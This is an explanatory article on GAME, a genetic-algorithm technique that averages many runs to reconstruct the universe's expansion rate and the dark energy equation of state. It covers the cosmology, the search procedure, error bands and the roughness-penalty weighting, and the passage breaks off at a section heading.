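# GAME: genetic algorithms for reconstructing the expansion history of the universe

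## What GAME is and what it tries to measure

GAME (Genetic Algorithms with Marginalised Ensembles) estimates how fast the universe was expanding at different times in its past, and how quickly that rate was changing, without assuming a formula for the expansion. Most analyses take a formula from theory and adjust its few free numbers to fit the measurements. GAME instead runs a computer search for the formula, repeats the search many times with different settings, and averages the results. Matteo Peronaci and Matteo Martinelli, both in Rome, and Savvas Nesseris, of the Instituto de Física Teórica in Madrid, built it to test the standard model of cosmology. It is meant above all to test the model's assumption that dark energy, which makes the expansion speed up, has the same density at all times.

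The three posted a first preprint on 13 February 2026. On 28 April, the astrophysicist Paul M. Sutter described it for general readers in the Live Science article *New AI algorithms are 95% better at showing how the universe changes*. The "AI" in the headline is a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines and alters them at random. Astronomers have used such searches since the 1990s. The 95 per cent is the drop in accumulated error on the slope of one invented test function, compared with the earlier practice of keeping only the best-fitting formula. The section on invented data examines this figure.

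Peronaci (2026) presented this work on 5 June at the physics meeting Les Rencontres de Noirmoutier, in a fifteen-minute talk titled *Genetic Algorithms with Marginalised Ensembles for model-independent reconstruction of cosmological quantities*. A revised preprint added a second test on real data, from supernovae, probably after the talk, since Peronaci's slides still list supernovae among the next steps. The paper has appeared in the Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics. *A Genetic Algorithm Approach to Reconstructing Scalar-Tensor Lagrangians* (Artola, Alestas and colleagues, 2026) cites it as article 063 of the August issue and uses a version of its averaging step for a different problem. The code is public in matteoperonaci's GitHub repository *GAME* and extends an earlier genetic-algorithm package by Nesseris.

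GAME's reconstructions from real data agree with the standard model, within error bars that are very wide in places. The technique has not yet exposed "the cracks in our understanding of the cosmos", as Live Science suggested it might.

### The standard model and the expansion rate

The standard cosmological model is called ΛCDM. Λ (lambda) is the cosmological constant, a form of dark energy with constant density, and CDM is cold dark matter, which nobody has seen directly but whose gravity holds galaxies together. The model also includes ordinary matter and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It accounts for the expansion of space, the afterglow of the hot early universe (the cosmic microwave background), the amounts of the lightest elements and the formation of galaxies. Peronaci also lists a few open problems. Measurements of today's expansion rate disagree: those based on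 the early universe give about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and the best-known ones based on nearby stars and supernovae give about 73. Measurements also disagree, though less severely, about how clumpy matter is, and no one knows what dark energy is.

Cosmologists date events by redshift, written z. Light's wavelength stretches as space expands, and 1 + z is the factor by which it has grown since the light left its source. Light emitted at 500 nanometres that arrives at 1,000 has z = 1, and it left when distances between far-apart galaxies were half what they are now. A larger z means an earlier time. In the standard model, z = 1 is nearly 8 billion years ago and z = 2 is a little over 10 billion. The direct measurements of the expansion rate that GAME uses extend only to about z = 2.

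The expansion rate H(z) is the speed at which distances were growing at redshift z, divided by the distances themselves. It is usually given in kilometres per second per megaparsec, where a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. A rate of 70 means that a galaxy one megaparsec away recedes at 70 kilometres per second, and one twice as far away at 140. The Hubble constant, H0, is only the value of this rate today, at the left-hand end of the curve H(z). Live Science confuses the two when it calls the expansion rate "the Hubble constant". GAME tries to reconstruct the whole curve, whose shape contains the interesting physics.

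In the standard model with H0 = 70, the rate was about 123 at z = 1 and 208 at z = 2, so it has been falling all along. The expansion is nonetheless accelerating, in the sense that the distance between two given galaxies now grows by more kilometres each second than it did a few billion years ago. The rate is that speed divided by the distance, and it still falls because the distance has grown by a larger proportion than the speed.

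### Dark energy and its equation of state

The density of the universe's contents determines H(z). When all distances double, the same matter fills eight times the volume, so its density scales as (1+z)³. In the standard model, the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands. Cosmologists describe this difference with the equation of state w, the ratio of a substance's pressure to its energy density. Matter has negligible pressure compared with its energy density, so for matter w = 0. For a cosmological constant, w is exactly −1. Its density stays constant as a volume expands, so the energy inside must grow in proportion to the volume. An expanding substance gains energy only if its pressure is negative, and for the gain to keep the density constant, the pressure must equal minus the energy density.

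If w is constant, dark energy's density is proportional to (1+z) raised to the power 3(1+w), according to the relation on Peronaci's slides. At w = −1 the power is zero and the density never changes. At w = −0.9 the density would have been 23 per cent higher at z = 1 than today, and at w = −1.1 about 19 per cent lower. Values below −1, which cosmologists call phantom, mean that dark energy becomes denser as space expands. w need not be constant, so the quantity of interest is a function, w(z).

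These changes affect the expansion rate only slightly. If matter makes up 30 per cent of today's energy density and dark energy the other 70, moving w from −1 to −0.9 raises H at z = 1 from 123 to about 126, or 2.6 per cent. Testing the standard model through w requires detecting effects of that size in measurements that are often less precise.

### From H(z) to w(z)

Two equations connect the curve one can measure to the quantity one wants. The Friedmann equation is what general relativity gives for a universe that is the same everywhere on large scales. With flat space, and only matter and dark energy in it, it reads

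H(z)² / H0² = Ωm (1+z)³ + Ωde(z).

The left side is the square of the expansion rate relative to today's. Ωm is today's matter density as a share of today's total energy density, and multiplying it by (1+z)³ gives the matter density at redshift z in the same units. Ωde(z) is the dark energy density at redshift z, also divided by today's total. (The GAME preprint defines Ωde(z) with H(z) instead of H0. The equation balances only with H0, which Artola and colleagues use for their densities. The error does not affect the formula for w.) At z = 0 the left side is 1, so Ωm and Ωde(0) add up to 1. The equation omits radiation because its density is negligible at these redshifts, around a thousandth of matter's at z = 2.

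The second equation says how dark energy's density responds to expansion if it trades no energy with anything else. The fractional change in density, per unit of fractional change in 1+z, is 3(1+w). Solve that for w, then use the Friedmann equation to replace the dark energy density by what remains of H² once matter has gone:

w(z) = −1 + (1/3)(1+z) d/dz ln[ H(z)²/H0² − Ωm(1+z)³ ].

The term in square brackets is the dark energy density, obtained by subtraction. The derivative of its logarithm is the density's fractional rate of change with redshift, and the factor (1+z)/3 converts this rate into a departure of w from −1. If the density is constant, the rate is zero and w = −1, as in the standard model.

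Carrying out the derivative shows what a user of the formula has to supply:

w(z) = −1 + (1/3)(1+z) [ 2H(z)H′(z)/H0² − 3Ωm(1+z)² ] / [ H(z)²/H0² − Ωm(1+z)³ ].

Calculating w requires H′(z), the slope of the expansion rate, because w describes how dark energy's density changes. A value of H at a single redshift therefore contains no information about w, however precise the measurement. Supernova distances depend on an integral over 1/H, so calculating w from them requires differentiating twice.

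How much the slope matters depends on the redshift. The table shows the results of applying the formula with one mistake at a time, assuming the standard model is exactly true with H0 = 70 and Ωm = 0.30.

| Redshift | True H | True slope H′ | w if the slope is 10% too steep | w if Ωm is taken as 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 31.5 | −0.96 | −1.03 |
| 1 | 123 | 71.6 | −0.66 | −1.30 |
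| 2 | 208 | 95.6 | +0.16 | −4.38 |

The correct value in every row is −1. A slope error of a tenth has little effect on the result today but ruins it at z = 2, because both the numerator and denominator are differences between large numbers. At z = 2, the scaled H² is 8.8, of which matter contributes 8.1 and dark energy the remaining 0.7.

The last column has the same cause. An error of 0.02 in the matter density is plausible, since the GAME analysis uses in turn two values that differ by that much, 0.315 from the Planck satellite's map of the microwave background and 0.295 from the first data release of DESI, a large galaxy survey. Subtracting too much matter leaves too little dark energy in the past, so dark energy appears to have grown since. By about z = 2.3, the bracket in this example reaches zero and the formula has no answer.

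### What the formula takes for granted

The data enter the formula through H and H′. The rest of the formula comes from theory, so an error in the theory would look like a property of dark energy.

Flatness is one such assumption. If space is slightly curved, the Friedmann equation has another term, which scales as (1+z)². The formula omits this term, so its effect appears as dark energy. A curvature term equal to one per cent of today's total would shift the inferred w at z = 1 from its true value of −1 to about −0.96. That shift is small compared with present errors on direct measurements of H, but would not be small compared with the errors cosmologists hope to achieve.

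The formula also assumes that dark energy and dark matter don't exchange energy. Suppose dark matter slowly turned into dark energy whose true w is exactly −1. There would then have been more matter in the past than today's amount scaled by (1+z)³. The subtraction would count the excess as dark energy, so dark energy would seem to have been denser in the past, and the formula would give a w above −1.

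General relativity is the assumption with the most theory behind its alternatives. Artola and colleagues work with scalar-tensor theories, in which an extra field changes the strength of gravity over time. The expansion equations in these theories have terms that general relativity lacks. Artola and colleagues group these terms into an "effective" dark energy density and pressure, so that the Friedmann equation keeps its usual form. The ratio of this pressure to this density is an effective w that obeys the usual conservation law. Anyone who applied the ordinary formula to such a universe would therefore get a well-behaved w(z), but no fluid with that pressure would exist. This w(z) could even cross −1, which a single ordinary field under general relativity cannot do smoothly. Artola and colleagues add that the split into gravity and effective dark energy is not unique, which makes it even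 harder to interpret w(z) as a property of a substance.

Peronaci writes in the slides that if w differs from −1, "We need a new model!" That is right for the true w, but a w computed from H(z) can differ from −1 for several reasons. Changing dark energy, an exchange of energy with dark matter, and modified gravity would each be a discovery and count against ΛCDM, though we could not tell them apart from the curve alone. Curvature would also be a discovery, but a cosmological constant could survive it. A wrong value of Ωm would not be a discovery, yet it can produce the largest departures from −1, as the table shows. The GAME analysis sensibly runs the calculation with more than one value of Ωm, because a departure that appears or disappears with the choice of Ωm is not evidence about dark energy.

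Conversely, if dark energy has w above −1 but the analysis assumes too high a matter density, the inferred w could be close to −1 over some range of redshift. Agreement with the standard model therefore depends on the assumed value of Ωm.

### In what sense the method is model-independent

Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris call their reconstruction model-independent, but the term applies only to the first half of the work. An ordinary test of the standard model starts from its formula for H(z), which has two free parameters, H0 and Ωm, and finds the values that fit best. Such a fit cannot show a shape that the formula does not contain. A common way to allow more shapes is to let w vary along a simple curve with two more free parameters, compute H(z) from that curve, and compare the result with the data. Because this method computes H from w, it does not require the slope of a measured curve,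 but the answer depends on the family of curves chosen for w. Artola and colleagues cite this dependence as one reason the recent hints of changing dark energy from DESI remain in dispute.

GAME assumes no formula for H(z). It builds candidate formulas from a grammar, a set of building blocks such as powers, exponentials and logarithms, and selects among them by how well they fit the data. The grammar restricts what the search can find, but not to the shapes predicted by a particular theory of dark energy. If the true expansion history had a bump that no one had thought of, GAME could in principle find it.

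Deriving w(z) from H(z) requires general relativity, flat space, separately conserved dark energy and a value of Ωm taken from elsewhere. "Model-independent" is a fair description of the reconstructed H(z) and its slope. The reconstructed w(z) doesn't assume any form for dark energy's history, but it does depend on the theory of gravity and the matter density.

### Error bars and chi-squared

Every measurement of H(z) has an error bar, usually one standard deviation (1σ). If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within 1σ of the measured one about 68 per cent of the time and within 2σ about 95 per cent of the time. A result of w = −0.90 ± 0.13 is less than 1σ from −1, the standard model's value, so it gives no reason to doubt that model. If the error were 0.02, the same result would be 5σ away, and cosmologists would take the discrepancy very seriously.

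To judge a whole curve they use chi-squared, written χ²: take the gap between curve and measurement at each data point, divide by that point's error bar, square the result, and add up. Suppose there are only two measurements, 113 ± 10 at z = 1 and 248 ± 20 at z = 2. The standard-model curve from the table passes through 123 and 208. It misses the first point by one error bar and the second by two, so χ² = 1 + 4 = 5. That is on the high side, since a correct curve scores about 1 per data point on average, but chance alone gives 5 or more in about 8 per cent of cases. (When measurements share some of their errors, as those of supernovae do, the sum also has to take account of how the errors move together. The principle is the same.)

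A rival curve that passes through 118 at z = 1 and 228 at z = 2 misses the first data point by half an error bar and the second by a full one. Its χ² is therefore 1.25, and a search that ranks curves only by χ² will place it above the standard model. But if the standard model is true, the rival has fitted the noise. Its values are wrong by 4 per cent at z = 1 and 10 per cent at z = 2, and its average slope between the two points is wrong by 29 per cent.

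## How a genetic algorithm finds a formula, and why its slope is unreliable

The ordinary genetic algorithm, which is GAME's baseline, ranks formulas only by χ². After enough rounds, it finds a formula that fits the data about as well as the standard model, and sometimes slightly better. But the slope of that formula is unreliable.

### Evolving a formula

The user first chooses a grammar and sets how many formulas the program holds at once (the population), what share of them survives each round, how often the program recombines or alters them, and how many rounds (generations) it runs. A number called the seed determines the computer's random choices, so the user can reproduce a run exactly with the same seed and settings, or get a different run by changing the seed.

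Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris explain the procedure with a population of three formulas. Suppose the program draws x², exp x and sin x, with χ² values of 300, 200 and 600. With a selection rate of two thirds, it keeps exp x and x² and drops sin x. It then fills the empty place by crossover, which combines parts of two surviving formulas, and mutation, which changes some part at random. In the example, crossover divides exp x by x², and mutation changes the x inside the exponential to x³, which gives exp(x³)/x². The program scores the new population and repeats the process. After the last generation, the hundredth in this example, it returns the formula with the lowest χ².

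Since the survivors pass unchanged into the next generation, the lowest χ² can never rise. It falls in steps, with long flat stretches when no new formula beats the best so far. A single run can't show whether a flat stretch means that the search has found the best formula its grammar allows or that it is stuck at a local minimum, a mediocre formula that no small change improves.

Real runs are much larger. To reconstruct H(z), Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris use 100 formulas and 3,000 generations and keep 30 per cent each time, so each run scores about 210,000 formulas. They set the crossover and mutation rates to 85 per cent. Nesseris and García-Bellido (2012), in *A new perspective on Dark Energy modeling via Genetic Algorithms*, gave 5 to 10 per cent as the usual range for mutation and warned that the search might not converge with much higher rates. The GAME team found by trial that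 a high rate keeps the population varied and makes it less likely to settle too early. The two figures may not be comparable, because the older one is the chance that any given part of a formula changes. Mutation in GAME also affects only the new formulas, not the survivors.

The new formula in the three-formula example is infinite at x = 0. If no measurement lies near zero, this doesn't affect its χ², which depends only on the curve's values at the data points.

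### What kind of AI this is

Peronaci (2025) calls the method "a machine learning technique" in the talk abstract *Testing ΛCDM cosmological model with Genetic Algorithms*. This is fair because the program works out a function from examples. But it contains no neural network or language model, and nobody trains it beforehand. Each run starts with random formulas. The result is an ordinary formula that anyone can write down and differentiate exactly.

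Strictly speaking, "genetic algorithm" is also the wrong name, because a genetic algorithm in the narrow sense evolves lists of numbers. In *Genetic algorithm demystified for cosmological parameter estimation*, Bernardo and Chen (2025) evolve 3,000 candidates, each a set of values for the Hubble constant, the matter density and the curvature of space in the standard formula for the expansion. Such a search can find better values but not a new formula. Evolving the formula itself is genetic programming, which Medel-Esquivel, Gómez-Vargas and colleagues (2023) treat as a separate method in *Cosmological parameter estimation with Genetic Algorithms*. Most cosmologists who evolve formulas still call the method a genetic algorithm.

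Bernardo and Chen also show that the choice of score can strongly affect the result under "roulette wheel" selection, in which a candidate's chance of breeding is proportional to its score. With a score of −χ²/2, the population was still spread almost evenly over the allowed values after 100 generations. With exp(−χ²/2), it gathered around the good values. This choice would make no difference to GAME, which selects by rank, because both scores put the candidates in the same order.

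### Removing an unknown scale

A random formula can have the right shape and the wrong size. H(z) runs from about 70 today to about 200 at z = 2, while the formula 1 + z runs from 1 to 3. Without help, the search would spend many generations looking for a suitable multiplier. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris calculate the multiplier instead. If f is the candidate and y₀ the unknown multiplier, the χ² of the curve y₀f is

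χ²(y₀) = A − 2By₀ + Cy₀²,

where A is the sum of y²/σ² over the data points, B the sum of fy/σ² and C the sum of f²/σ², with y the measured value and σ its error bar. This is a parabola in y₀. Its lowest point lies at y₀ = B/C, and the χ² there is

χ²min = A − B²/C.

The program uses this minimum as the candidate's score. Without a multiplier, the formulas 1 + z and 1 + z² fit the same two measurements, 113 ± 10 at z = 1 and 248 ± 20 at z = 2, almost equally badly, with χ² values of 273 and 271. The best multiplier for 1 + z is 65.9, which lowers its χ² to 9.9. For 1 + z² it is 52.3, which lowers χ² to 1.2. Only the second shape fits these data well, and the program can now use that difference from the first generation.

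The same method works for an unknown constant that adds to the curve, such as a calibration error. A is then the sum of (f − y)²/σ², B the sum of (y − f)/σ² and C the sum of 1/σ², so B/C is the weighted average gap between data and curve. The procedure is minimisation, although Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris call it marginalisation. Marginalising would mean averaging over all values of y₀, which for a multiplier would add a term, ln C, and bring back the dependence on the size of f that they want to remove.

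For the expansion rate, the multiplier includes the Hubble constant, H0. GAME treats H0 as a factor to eliminate and reports no value for it, so it does not bear on the dispute over whether H0 is closer to 67 or 73. In the example above, both formulas equal 1 at z = 0, so their multipliers, 66 and 52, are also their estimates of H0, even though both come from the same two measurements. The formula for w(z) needs only the ratio H(z)/H0, so an overall factor cancels as long as H0 is the same curve's value at z = 0.

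### From supernovae to resampled data

The technique came to dark energy through supernovae, exploding stars whose apparent brightness gives their distance. Bogdanos and Nesseris (2009), in *Genetic algorithms and supernovae type Ia analysis*, fitted 307 of them. Their program stored each candidate as a string of 100 numbers, which the rules of the grammar translated into a formula. Crossover cut two strings at the same place and swapped the tails. With 200 candidates and 1,000 generations, one run produced this formula for the distance modulus, a logarithmic measure of distance (leaving out an additive constant):

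μ(z) = ln[ z^2.17145 (e^z + z − z^2.82) ].

Most of the formula has no physical meaning, but its first exponent is almost exactly 5/ln 10, the value that makes distance proportional to redshift for nearby objects, as it should be. The search found this value only after Bogdanos and Nesseris added an artificial data point with a tiny error bar at small redshift, where the first formulas had behaved unphysically.

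Bogdanos and Nesseris also left sine and cosine out of the grammar. Formulas with periodic terms generally had a lower χ² because they could follow the scatter between closely spaced supernovae, but Bogdanos and Nesseris saw little theoretical reason to believe the oscillations were real.

When someone fits a theory with adjustable parameters, the error band comes from how far each parameter can move before χ² rises too much. A formula from a genetic search has no parameters left to move, so Bogdanos and Nesseris generated 100 artificial data sets with random noise and ran the whole search again on each. Some of the searches failed to converge, and the resulting estimates of the matter density averaged 0.633 ± 0.584. They then discarded every value more than 2σ from the mean, recalculated, and repeated this until no value fell outside that range, which left 0.308 ± 0.029. Trimming of this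 kind narrows an error bar whether or not the discarded runs were faulty, so I would not rely much on the 0.029.

Nesseris and Shafieloo (2010), in *A model independent null test on the cosmological constant*, applied the search to 397 supernovae. From the fitted distances they derived H(z), and from that the quantity

Om(z) = [H(z)²/H0² − 1] / [(1+z)³ − 1].

In a flat universe with a cosmological constant, Om(z) equals the matter density at every redshift, so any change with redshift would be evidence against the standard model. The test needs neither H′(z) nor an assumed matter density, although H(z) still comes from the slope of the distance curve. Nesseris and Shafieloo found the standard model consistent with the data at the 2σ level. They estimated the errors with the bootstrap method. They drew 397 supernovae at random from the real sample, allowing repeats, ran the search on the new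 set, and repeated the process many times.

### An error band without resampling

Resampling requires a complete search for every new data set. In 2012, Nesseris and García-Bellido replaced it with a calculation that needs only the best formula and the data. They gave every possible curve a probability proportional to exp(−χ²/2) and worked out how wide a band around the best curve must be to hold 68 per cent of the total probability. The calculation uses a path integral, which is a sum over all possible curves.

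Such sums are usually very hard. This one is easy because Nesseris and García-Bellido let the curve's value at each data point vary independently of its values elsewhere. The sum then splits into one bell curve per data point, centred on the measurement y and with its error bar σ as the width. If the best formula has the value f there, the half-width δ of the band solves

½ { erf[(δ + f − y)/(√2 σ)] + erf[(δ − f + y)/(√2 σ)] } = 0.683,

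where erf, the error function, measures areas under a bell curve. If the formula passes exactly through the measurement, δ equals σ. If it misses by one error bar, δ is about 1.5σ. Solving the equation point by point would give a ragged band, so they fit a smooth one, δ(x) = a + bx + cx², and require its edge to remain a reasonable fit to the data.

They tried this on 31 invented measurements, and the band looked much like those from the bootstrap and from an ordinary parameter fit. The method was also far quicker than the bootstrap. Later work adopted it, including *Hints of dark energy anisotropic stress using Machine Learning* (Arjona and Nesseris, 2020), and GAME uses it for the part of its error that comes from measurement noise.

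In the same test, the search found a formula with a χ² of 30.76, while the correct formula, with its three parameters adjusted to the data, had a χ² of 31.80. The improvement of 1.04 comes from fitting noise, though Nesseris and García-Bellido took the lower value as a sign that the method describes data well.

Treating the points as independent means that the band does not narrow as similar data accumulate, because both quantities that the smooth fit minimises grow in proportion to the number of data points. The band from an ordinary parameter fit narrows with the square root of that number, so agreement between the methods at 31 points does not guarantee agreement at 1,000.

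The problem is worse for the slope. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris get the error on the slope by differentiating δ(x). If the band has constant width, this derivative is zero, so the slope would have no measurement error at all. They acknowledge that the rule does not hold in general and defend it by treating the errors as small Gaussian fluctuations around the best fit. But this does not specify how the errors at neighbouring points are related, which the error on the slope depends on. Identical errors leave the slope unchanged, while independent errors can make it almost anything, even if the band has the same width in both cases.

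### Small ripples, large slopes

Adding 0.01 sin(50x) to any smooth curve moves the curve by at most 0.01, too little to see beside error bars of 0.1. But it changes the slope by 0.5 cos(50x), which can be as large as 0.5. The largest change in slope is the ripple's height times its frequency, and χ² constrains only the height.

With 20 measurements and error bars of 0.1, adding this ripple to the true curve raises χ² by about 0.1 on average, but random noise typically shifts that change by about 0.6 in either direction. The rippled curve therefore has a lower χ² than the true curve in about 44 per cent of cases. If the search can also turn the ripple upside down, one of the two versions has a lower χ² than the true curve in about 87 per cent of cases.

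A small ripple in H(z) can cause a large error in w, the dark energy equation of state. If the standard model is right, with H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30, adding a ripple of sin(20z) kilometres per second per megaparsec to H(z) makes the inferred w swing between about −2 and 0 near z = 1. The ripple's amplitude is only a tenth of a typical error bar. Reconstructions from distances have the same problem. Nesseris and Shafieloo tested their search on simulated standard-model data, recovered the distance curve to within 0.1 per cent, and concluded that it did not overfit. But a 0.1 per cent ripple in distance with the frequency of sin(50z) would change H(z) by up to 7 per cent at z = 1, and computing w would require differentiating once more.

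GAME's grammars contain no sines or cosines, so they cannot easily produce a regular ripple. They can still produce unwanted bends, especially at the ends of the data range, where measurements constrain the slope from only one side. For example, if the error in a formula is a degree-seven polynomial that stays within 0.01 of zero between x = 0 and x = 2, it can change the slope by up to 0.07 at the midpoint and up to 0.49 at either end. In cosmology, the present day (z = 0) is one end of the range. No data constrain the formula beyond the last data point, and Nesseris and García-Bellido advise against using it there.

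The grammar matters too, and not only through sines. Nesseris and Shafieloo fitted the same 397 supernovae with different building blocks:

| Building blocks | Generations | Lowest χ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polynomials, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm | 3,000 | 465.19 |
| The same, plus Legendre polynomials | 3,000 | 477.87 |
| Polynomials only | 3,000 | 468.19 |
| Polynomials only | 6,000 | 462.56 |
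| Standard model, for comparison | none | 465.51 |

Adding Legendre polynomials to the grammar made the fit worse by more than 12. The larger grammar contains every formula of the smaller one, so the search had missed a better fit that was available to it. Which grammar fits better also depends on when the user stops the search. The mixed grammar fits better than the polynomials after 3,000 generations, but worse after 6,000. The mixed grammar's formula fits the supernovae as well as the standard model does, but it contains trigonometric terms, and Om(z) computed from it oscillates strongly.

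Even with the grammar and all other settings fixed, the formula can depend on the search's random starting point, which is set by a seed. Bogdanos and Nesseris wrote in 2009 that the search usually converges to the same solution for a given data set, but also that each run may give a different, equally good formula. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris now report that different seeds can produce substantially different best formulas. In their test runs, the curves lie close together where there are data, but their slopes spread apart, most of all near the ends.

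The baseline method picks the formula with the lowest χ² from all these runs, often by a margin too small to be meaningful, and uses that formula's slope. Peronaci calls this the "derivative" trap. GAME keeps the other runs and averages over them.

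## How GAME combines many runs into one curve

In GAME's average, formulas that are both smooth and close to the data count for more. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the search once for each combination of grammar and seed, and keep the formula with the lowest χ² from each run.
2. Calculate the roughness R of each formula, which is the integral of its squared second derivative over the range of the data.
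3. Choose a number λ, which sets how much roughness counts, and give each formula the score S = χ² + λR. (This λ has nothing to do with the cosmological constant Λ.)
4. Give each formula a weight W proportional to exp(−S/2), and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Average the formulas with these weights, and average their slopes with the same weights.

The baseline method stops after the first step and returns the formula with the lowest χ² of all.

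### The runs and their building blocks

Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris used these settings for their three reconstructions:

| Setting | Test function | Expansion rate H(z) | Supernova distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 99 | 150 | 80 |
| Building blocks | Polynomials, x/(1+x) | Polynomials, exponentials, x/(1+x) | Logarithms, x/(1+x) |
| Seeds per grammar | 33 | 10 | 80 |
| Formulas held at once | 100 | 100 | 40 |
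| Generations | 3,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Share kept each round | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Crossover and mutation rates | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The search combines the blocks by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It scores, in all, about 21 million formulas for the test function, 31 million for H(z) and just under a million for the supernovae.

GAME searches for the test function with three grammars: polynomials alone, x/(1+x) alone, and the two together. The test function contains an exponential, which none of these grammars includes, so the search can only approximate the function.

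Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris's list of grammars for H(z) is probably incomplete. It includes all three blocks together in every possible order, polynomials paired with exponentials in both orders, and each block alone. With 10 seeds each, these 11 grammars would give 110 runs, not 150. Adding the two missing pairs, each in both orders, gives 15 grammars and exactly 150 runs.

Reordering the blocks should not change which formulas are possible. It presumably changes how the program turns random numbers into formulas, much as a new seed would, but it also changes how often each grammar runs. If there were 15 entries, 60 of the 150 runs had all three blocks and only 10 had polynomials alone. Since every run enters the average on the same terms, these unequal counts favor some kinds of formula before the program uses any data.

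The block x/(1+x) adds another preference. It comes from the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula, the usual two-parameter description of changing dark energy:

w(z) = w₀ + wₐ z/(1+z).

Here w₀ is today's equation of state and wₐ sets how much it changes. The fraction z/(1+z) is 0 today, 0.5 at z = 1 and 0.67 at z = 2, and it levels off towards 1. GAME uses this fraction to build H(z) or the supernova distances, not w(z), so its results need not follow the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula. But the fraction makes it easy to build curves that bend gently and then flatten. A narrow bump in the expansion history would need a long combination of building blocks, which the search might never find. The grammar therefore acts as a prior, an assumption about which answers are plausible, though it isn't written as a probability.

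The supernova runs all use the same grammar and differ only in their seed, so they don't show how the result would change if the grammar had different building blocks.

Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to when a run stops. With the baseline method, a few more generations can change which formula ranks first and make the reported slope jump, even if the top two formulas have almost the same χ². In an average, two such formulas have similar weights, so the result hardly changes when their ranks swap.

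### What the roughness penalty does

The second derivative measures how quickly a curve's slope changes, so roughness is zero for a straight line and large for a curve with ripples or sharp bends. The test function, a smooth curve with a single maximum, has R ≈ 0.4 between x = 0 and x = 2. The ripple 0.01 sin(50x), which is barely detectable in the data, has R ≈ 625. If λ is 0.01, adding this ripple to a smooth curve raises S by about 6 and divides the curve's weight by more than 20.

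Unlike χ², R also depends on how a formula behaves between data points. A formula that rises sharply between two measurements and comes back down can have an excellent χ², but its roughness will be very large. The program calculates R on a grid of points, so it could still miss a spike narrower than the grid spacing.

The size of R depends on the quantity being reconstructed. The standard model's H(z) between z = 0 and z = 2, with H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30, has R ≈ 2,200 in units of (km/s/Mpc)², over 5,000 times the value for the test function. So a λ that suits one data set can be useless for another. R also has to include the formula's multiplier. Otherwise, halving a formula and doubling its multiplier would cut R to a quarter without changing the curve.

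Requiring smoothness biases the curve toward a straight line, which is the smoothest possible curve, but the standard model's H(z) is not straight. For example, a straight line from 70 at z = 0 to 208 at z = 2 matches the standard model at both ends and has zero roughness. With a matter density of 0.30, however, it gives w = −0.49 today instead of −1. The data limit this bias, since the line is about 16 above the standard model's value at z = 1. Even so, a λ that is too large would distort w, and one that is too small would let the ripples back in.

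The weight is the product of exp(−χ²/2) and exp(−λR/2). Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris interpret the first factor as the likelihood, the probability of the data if the curve is right, and the second as a prior that favours smooth curves. The product would then be the posterior, the probability of the curve given the data. This analogy is useful but loose. The program chooses λ using the same data, whereas a prior should not depend on them. The program also counts a formula once for every run that ends in it. If 40 of the 99 runs find the same formula, it gets 40 times the weight it would get from a single run, so a formula's weight depends partly on how easy it is to find.

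### A worked example

Suppose three runs return formulas A, B and C. A fits best but is very wiggly, C is slightly smoother than B but fits worse, and at the last data point their slopes are 140, 90 and 80. With λ = 0.2, the scores and weights are:

| Formula | χ² | R | S | Weight | Weight from χ² alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 | 40 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| B | 19 | 5 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
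| C | 21 | 4 | 21.8 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Subtracting the lowest score, 20, from each S leaves 6, 0 and 1.8. Applying exp(−S/2) to these differences gives 0.05, 1 and 0.41, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights in the table.

The baseline method would select A and give a slope of 140. Averaging with weights from χ² alone would give 116, because A would still get more than half the weight. GAME gives 89, so most of the improvement in this example comes from the roughness penalty. Averaging helps more when there are many formulas with unrelated wiggles, which partly cancel.

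The averaged curve can't fit much worse than the formulas that go into it. Because χ² and the roughness R are both sums of squares, the curve's χ² is at most the weighted average of the individual values, here 19.5, and its roughness is at most 5.9. Its slope is exactly the weighted average of the individual slopes.

That is not true of w(z), which involves squares and a division. Averaging w(z) over every run would give a different answer from computing it once from the averaged curve, and a single run whose dark energy density passed through zero could ruin the average. GAME averages H(z) and its slope first, then computes w(z).

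### Choosing λ

To choose λ, the program tries a dense grid of values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and finds the formula with the lowest S at each one. In the worked example, A has the lowest S for λ below about 0.03, B from there to 2, and C above 2. Even with a hundred or more runs, only a few formulas ever have the lowest S, because a formula that is both rougher and further from the data than another can't have the lowest S at any λ. The remaining formulas play no part in choosing λ but still enter the final average.

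The program then plots the winners on logarithmic axes, with roughness on one and χ² on the other. The plot is called an L-curve because the points often form an approximate L. Moving from C to B lowers χ² by 2 and raises roughness by 1, whereas moving from B to A lowers χ² by only 1 and raises roughness by 35. B is therefore the elbow of the curve, and GAME takes λ from the range in which B is the winner.

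Two details of this procedure are vague, and both can affect the result. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris use a "representative value" of λ from the range in which the elbow formula wins, but this range can be wide. In the example, the averaged slope is 89 with λ = 0.2, which is near the middle of B's range on a logarithmic scale. It would be 109 at the lower end, where λ = 0.03, and 85 at the upper end.

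The paper also defines the elbow in two ways. One is the point where the curve bends most sharply. The other, given as the rule used in practice, is the point farthest from a straight line between the curve's two ends. These can be different points. Suppose a fourth run returns formula D, with a χ² of 17.5 and a roughness of 10,000. The sharpest bend is still at B, but D has moved one end of the line so far that A is now the farthest point from it. A scores best for λ between 0.00005 and 0.03. If the program takes λ = 0.001, A's weight rises back to 0.54, almost the 0.55 that χ² alone gave it among the first three runs. D's own weight is only 0.005, but adding it has undone the penalty on the other formulas. Anyone who uses GAME should check that λ does not change when they remove the roughest few runs.

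The distance rule can't choose an end point as the elbow if there are at least three winners, because both end points have a distance of zero. This is a safeguard, since one end point is normally the formula with the lowest χ², which the baseline method would have chosen.

### Where the L-curve fails

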